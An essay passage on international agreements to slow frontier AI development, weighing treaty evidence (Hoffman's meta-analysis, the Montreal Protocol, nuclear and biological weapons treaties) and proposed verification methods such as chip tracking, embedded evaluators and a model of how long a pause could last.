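Many opponents fear that a rival will cheat. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made a version of this argument four months before the company's chief executive called for pacing. It said that AI would soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead of China. If falling behind is itself a disaster, a state needs more confidence in its rival before it shows restraint. Suppose that a state that shows restraint while the other races loses a further 20. At a risk of 10%, it would need to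 be 80% sure that the other state would also show restraint, instead of 40%, before restraint made sense.

This is a good argument against unverified restraint, but a much weaker one against building ways to verify it. Staying ahead might reduce the risk of Chinese domination for a coalition of democracies, but it would not protect anyone from an American system that escaped its developers' control. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a closed group of states cannot contain global dangers.

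Delaying AI also harms people who would have benefited from it sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still wants to slow AI development because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The objection about lost benefits applies fully to a halt, partly to a slowdown, and hardly at all to an incident channel.

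Other critics worry about who would control a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, and especially to giving so much power to the head of the company that is currently winning the race. An agreed slowdown could protect Anthropic's position just as it prepares to sell shares. Embedded evaluators reduce this danger only if the companies they inspect can't choose or dismiss them. Moving control to governments creates a different danger, since officials who can suspend a model without published rules could do so to punish a company they dislike. An international body would be further from voters than either. A narrow mandate, publicly stated reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would help, though an emergency may not leave time for appeals.

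A badly designed pause could also leave the world no safer. It could come too early, when models are still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Amodei raised this objection to a pause in 2023, and Bostrom's timing model also suggests that a pause can come too early. A pause could also cover the wrong activity. If it stopped companies from training large models but let them keep buying chips, they could jump to much larger models when it ended, and safety researchers would have less experience with intermediate systems.

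Supporters of coordination disagree about whether a slowdown or verification should come first. The writer in the Korea Times wants the slowdown first, to allow time to build verification, while the signatories of the July letter want the verification tools first. In the game, a slowdown without verification holds only if both governments believe the risk is high and trust each other, and neither Washington nor Beijing currently meets both conditions. But inspectors need time to develop their methods, and AI companies will keep advancing their systems in the meantime. Amodei offers a partial solution, because his evaluators can start work inside American companies before any treaty exists.

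What they learn there may not transfer easily to China. A treaty that assumes independent regulators would fit badly with China's political system, where local governments might interfere with inspections and companies might evade them. It would be better for the treaty to specify what inspectors must be able to measure and how competent they must be, which is closer to how China already oversees its civil nuclear industry.

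## Checking the evidence that international agreements work

A government that signs an AI treaty is relying on the other parties to keep it. The expectation that they will needs the same kinds of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor demand for estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Supporters of institutions have more past cases to draw on, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, while countries have signed a great many treaties, although few resemble the one these supporters want.

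### What 224 studies of treaties found

In August 2022 Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and his colleagues published the first attempt to pool the measured effects of treaties across many fields. Hoffman said in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the work took ten years. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of these gave enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis, and that they covered 53 treaties.

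The studies measured very different things, including trade, health and child labour. Poirier and Hoffman say in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that they converted the results into Z-statistics to compare them. A Z-statistic is normally an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is a measure of how far chance could have thrown the estimate off. Suppose a study estimates that a treaty cut pollution by 4%. If the standard error is one percentage point, Z is 4, which is strong evidence of an effect. If the standard error is four points, Z is 1, which is too low to rule out chance. A low Z-statistic can therefore mean that a treaty did little, or that researchers had too little data to detect its effect.

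Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Researchers found more child labour in countries that joined the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

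The team also compared four features of treaty design. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference in treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement was the only feature linked to better results. A treaty has enforcement if a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Treaties negotiated by a handful of countries also did better than those with hundreds of signatories.

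This is awkward for supporters of an AI agreement because an incident channel, embedded evaluators and data-centre inspections all provide oversight or transparency without imposing penalties.

### How far the synthesis reaches

The meta-analysis covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, or about one in 5,000, with an average of about nine for each of its six policy areas. The evidence on security treaties is even more limited for AI, because the team included only treaties with more than two members. This excludes the agreements between Washington and Moscow to limit missiles and missile defences, which are the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade may have been too little studied. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported that environmental and human rights treaties may have done more harm than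 good, which goes further than this evidence allows, because a lack of measurable effect doesn't show that a treaty did harm.

The result about enforcement is a correlation, and governments choose which treaties to sign. They are more willing to accept penalties when they already mean to comply, so an enforceable treaty may succeed because of who joined it. In that case, adding penalties to an AI treaty might only drive away the governments that most need restraining. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the four features mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% probability that at least one would pass the usual 95% test. However, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the protocol that the team published before it had results, lists enforcement among its planned analyses.

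The timing of the effects also makes enforcement an unlikely explanation for them. Studies found the largest effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from its entry into force. Penalties usually apply only once a treaty is in force, so if they caused the effects, the effects should appear after that. Hoffman thinks the negotiations themselves change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they have already begun to change. An official can reasonably conclude from this synthesis that a signature is little proof that a treaty works, but not that an AI treaty would fail or that penalties would make it succeed.

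### The Montreal Protocol

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments were still not sure enough to promise cuts. They committed themselves to research instead in that year's Vienna Convention (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the same year. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on CFCs, in September 1987, before the measurements that settled the cause of the hole were published.

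The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had models of how much ozone the world might lose, but they did not need to agree on how likely those models were to be right. They started with partial cuts and tightened them several times as the evidence improved. Countries have since phased out about 98% of the substances the treaty covers. It is the best-known success among environmental treaties, though as a group these showed no measurable effect in Hoffman's synthesis.

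Compliance was easy to check because fairly few companies made CFCs, governments had to report production and trade, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the gases in the air. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was costly. The companies could sell substitutes.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Monitoring exposed the cheating and helped to end it, but detection took about six years. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but a developer secretly training a forbidden AI system would probably finish within that time.

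### Nuclear safeguards

When states signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, nobody doubted the harm nuclear weapons could do, because two cities had already been destroyed. Governments were unsure how many more countries would build the bomb and whether anyone would use it again. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Finke adds that Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or more. These were Kennedy's own judgements, much like Hubinger's 10%, and other governments could sign the treaty without sharing them.

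Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, only five more than in 1963, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The difference between nine and the 25 that Kennedy forecast doesn't show that the treaty worked. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, and the weapons might not have spread that far even without a treaty.

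Statistical studies have not settled whether the treaty reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The main difficulty is again that countries choose whether to join. One country may never have wanted a bomb, so it gives up nothing by signing. Another may want one but sign under pressure from its allies, and inspections then make a bomb harder to build. In a third, new leaders who want a bomb may inherit a treaty that they would not have signed. All three have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb, so researchers can't tell them apart.

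In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem by comparing members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, against 1.14% for a member. At those rates, about half of non-members and one in nine members would start a weapons programme within ten years. CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, and notes that hidden differences between the countries would have to be quite large to reverse it. But governments do hide their intentions to pursue nuclear weapons, and the true effect may be impossible to identify from the data.

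The inspectors' findings are easier to establish. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons open their facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors track uranium and plutonium. No country has built a bomb while under these safeguards, but Iraq came close. In 1991 coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, when 25 is enough for a bomb. The agency had been checking that declared sites were used as declared, but had not been looking properly for undeclared ones. It then widened its task, and 133 countries have since accepted the tougher inspection rules it approved in 1997. The agency still largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

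North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The treaty has no penalties of its own, but other governments have imposed sanctions on suspected violators or attacked their facilities, sometimes using inspectors' findings. CSIS therefore considers the treaty useful for enforcement, although some critics call it worthless because it lacks penalties. If CSIS is right, comparing treaties only by the penalties written into them could miss much of their effect.

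The number of major powers may also affect whether an agreement works. *Durable institution under fire?* credits the treaty with much success under two superpowers and then under one, but asks whether it can survive among several competing powers, the conditions in which an AI treaty would have to begin.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example of a treaty that a major power signed and then broke. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992. Yet the convention does very well by the usual formal measures. States signed it in 1972, 189 have joined, and none has withdrawn. The United States now accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of the same.

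The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body. A state that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its commercial and defence secrets.

When the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, governments knew that germs could kill on a large scale, though they had no agreed estimate of how likely an attack was. Many of them also had little desire for the weapons they were giving up. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, when its leaders saw little military use for them. A country in that position would have complied without a treaty. The Soviet Union joined the convention and violated it. The convention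 may still have deterred other governments by making biological weapons shameful, but researchers cannot easily tell whether it prevented any programmes.

Inspecting for biological weapons would have been hard in any case, because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small sample is enough to start again after inspectors leave. In both respects, AI looks more like biological weapons than nuclear weapons.

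### How AI differs from all three

| | Ozone-depleting gases | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A small number of chemical companies | Governments | Governments, with equipment common in industry | Private companies, mostly |
| Civilian value | High, but substitutes exist | Power stations need fuel that inspectors can track | Vaccines and medicines use the same tools | Very high, with no obvious substitute |
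| Pace of change | Slow | Slow | Moderate | New models every few months |
| What inspectors can measure | Factory output, and gas in the air | Uranium and plutonium | Very little | Chips and electricity, but not copies of software |

Private ownership is the least of these differences, since the Montreal Protocol also regulated companies. Civilian value is a bigger obstacle. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the country being monitored. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI. Arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily distinguish the weapon from civilian goods and the weapon isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. AI meets neither condition, so arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.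 Limits on one activity, such as training runs that fill an entire data centre, have a better chance because few ordinary businesses do anything similar.

Copying hampers enforcement more than detection. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, inspectors could check that the equipment was gone. But a company that agrees to delete a dangerous model could delete it in front of an inspector and still keep a copy on a hidden drive. Inspectors could watch for the large numbers of chips needed to run the model widely, but they couldn't prove that it no longer existed.

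The speed of AI development makes the Vienna approach risky. The ozone layer was thinning slowly, so governments could spend two years on research before agreeing to limit CFCs. Finke therefore suggests reversing the order for AI by setting limits from the first day and then researching the conditions for lifting them.

### What has been tested and what is only proposed

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries they monitor. It also says that the vast majority of the methods it reviews are not ready and need years of research. Both claims can be true only if governments would accept crude and intrusive methods at first.

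The crudest method is to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty mentioned in the previous section, would require owners to power down any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. Much of this would use techniques the IAEA already has, including round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites. It is expensive because idle chips can't do legitimate work.

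Inspectors would prefer to let chips run and confirm that they are not training a forbidden model. The draft treaty proposes slowing the connections between chips, which would hamper large training runs more than everyday use, and building in controls that could disable a chip remotely. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which inspectors used such tools against a developer who was trying to fool them. The closest thing to a real test is the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into graphics cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks, cites a report from May 2022 that the limit had been defeated. A government would have more money and time than the hobbyists and software companies who beat it, but engineers designing for a treaty would also try harder than Nvidia did to keep users from removing the limit.

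Chip tracking is at an early stage. Export controls already restrict who may buy some advanced chips, but they don't track where every chip is or what it is computing. A register would be most useful if governments began it soon, because each year of delay adds more chips that they would have to find later. Better methods of spreading a training run over many small sites would make unregistered chips more dangerous.

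Embedded evaluators are further along, since they have started work at Anthropic. They can check whether a company does what it says with the systems it shows them, much as inspectors in Iraq did at the sites Iraq had declared. An evaluator based in a company's San Francisco office will not discover an undisclosed data centre elsewhere, let alone in another country. Verification therefore needs both evaluators and chip tracking, and neither has a record yet of detecting violations.

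### A model of how long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how inspection, even if it works, could become inadequate during a pause. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it have both paused. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, and the leader has that long to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that starts cheating after two years has far more computing power and catches up in 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI has advanced during those two years.

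The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter a cheat:

monitoring needed = temptation to cheat ÷ months available to respond.

In Gan's example, the temptation is 0.383, and the most monitoring that both countries would pay for is 0.0556 a month, so the agreement needs a response time of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months, when at least one country would do better to stop paying for the agreement. The agreement can last for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but the countries never have reason to start one if it costs twice as much.

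Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative, so the 18.9-month figure shouldn't be used for planning. Like Cotra's model of AI timelines, this model is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Chip growth matters a great deal. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to 10.9 months. A pause that also slowed data centre construction should last longer.

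The result also depends on the assumed risk of catastrophe. Gan's main example assumes that governments believe the risks are fairly mild. When he instead assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, no agreement is possible for the first six months, because the leader would be too afraid of racing to carry out its threat to restart. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 25%, cooperation is worth less to both sides and ends almost immediately. In this model, governments therefore have to argue about probabilities to know whether the institution will last, which putting institutions first was supposed to spare them.

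### The chance that an AI agreement would hold

Consider a treaty that would remove half the risk of catastrophe if countries kept it, but has only a 20% chance of holding. If a broken treaty achieves nothing, the expected reduction is

20% × 50% = 10%.

The treaty removes a tenth of the risk in expectation, so a 10% risk would fall to 9%. If it had an 80% chance of holding, it would remove two fifths of the risk in expectation, and the 10% risk would fall to 6%.

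Choosing between 20% and 80% requires a reference class, and which class to use is as open a question as it was for forecasts of extinction. In three of the agreements in Finke's survey, great powers capped their own weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships until 1936. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, led to a series of successors, the last of which has now expired. All three lasted more than ten years, and none is in force today.

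A simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases is Laplace's rule, which is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then divide the first total by the second. If success means lasting ten years, all three agreements succeeded and the rule gives 4/5, or 80%. If it means lasting indefinitely, none did and the rule gives 1/5, or 20%. The same history could therefore give a ten-year pause and a permanent ban very different starting odds. If success also requires that nobody cheats, the Washington treaty counts as a failure under either definition, because several of its parties broke it in spirit or outright.

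An official could choose from many other classes of agreement. They would expect little if they looked at the security treaties in Hoffman's synthesis, but more if they looked at agreements among small groups of countries with enforceable terms. They might add that a deal about chips is partly a trade agreement. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, reads the 1922 treaty as a warning against building institutions early. He argues that the naval race stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. But the Vienna Convention, which contained no binding cuts, gave governments a framework to use two years later, when they were ready to act. Work on verification methods that take years to develop also has to start before anyone is ready to sign.

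The chance that an agreement holds can change an official's decision as much as p(doom) can. On the invented figures in the previous section, a ten-year halt was worth its cost at any risk above about 6% if it held. If the halt has only a 20% chance of holding and costs the same either way, the break-even risk rises to 29%, which is higher than the concerned group's 25%. If a failed halt collapsed at once, most of its cost would disappear along with its benefit, and the break-even risk would stay near 6%. The worst case is a treaty that one country secretly breaks, pulling ahead while the other obeys.

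Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes that they are unrelated, and they may not be. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 25%, and that a treaty would halve it if the treaty held. Suppose also that the treaty has a 40% chance of holding if the risk is 25%, because governments can see the danger, and no chance if the risk is 0.1%. Its overall chance of holding is still 20%, but it now removes 2.5 percentage points from an average risk of 12.55%, which is a fifth of the risk instead of a tenth. This result depends on governments being more likely to keep their promises when they are frightened, and the Soviet Union built anthrax weapons after promising not to, even though it knew what anthrax could do.
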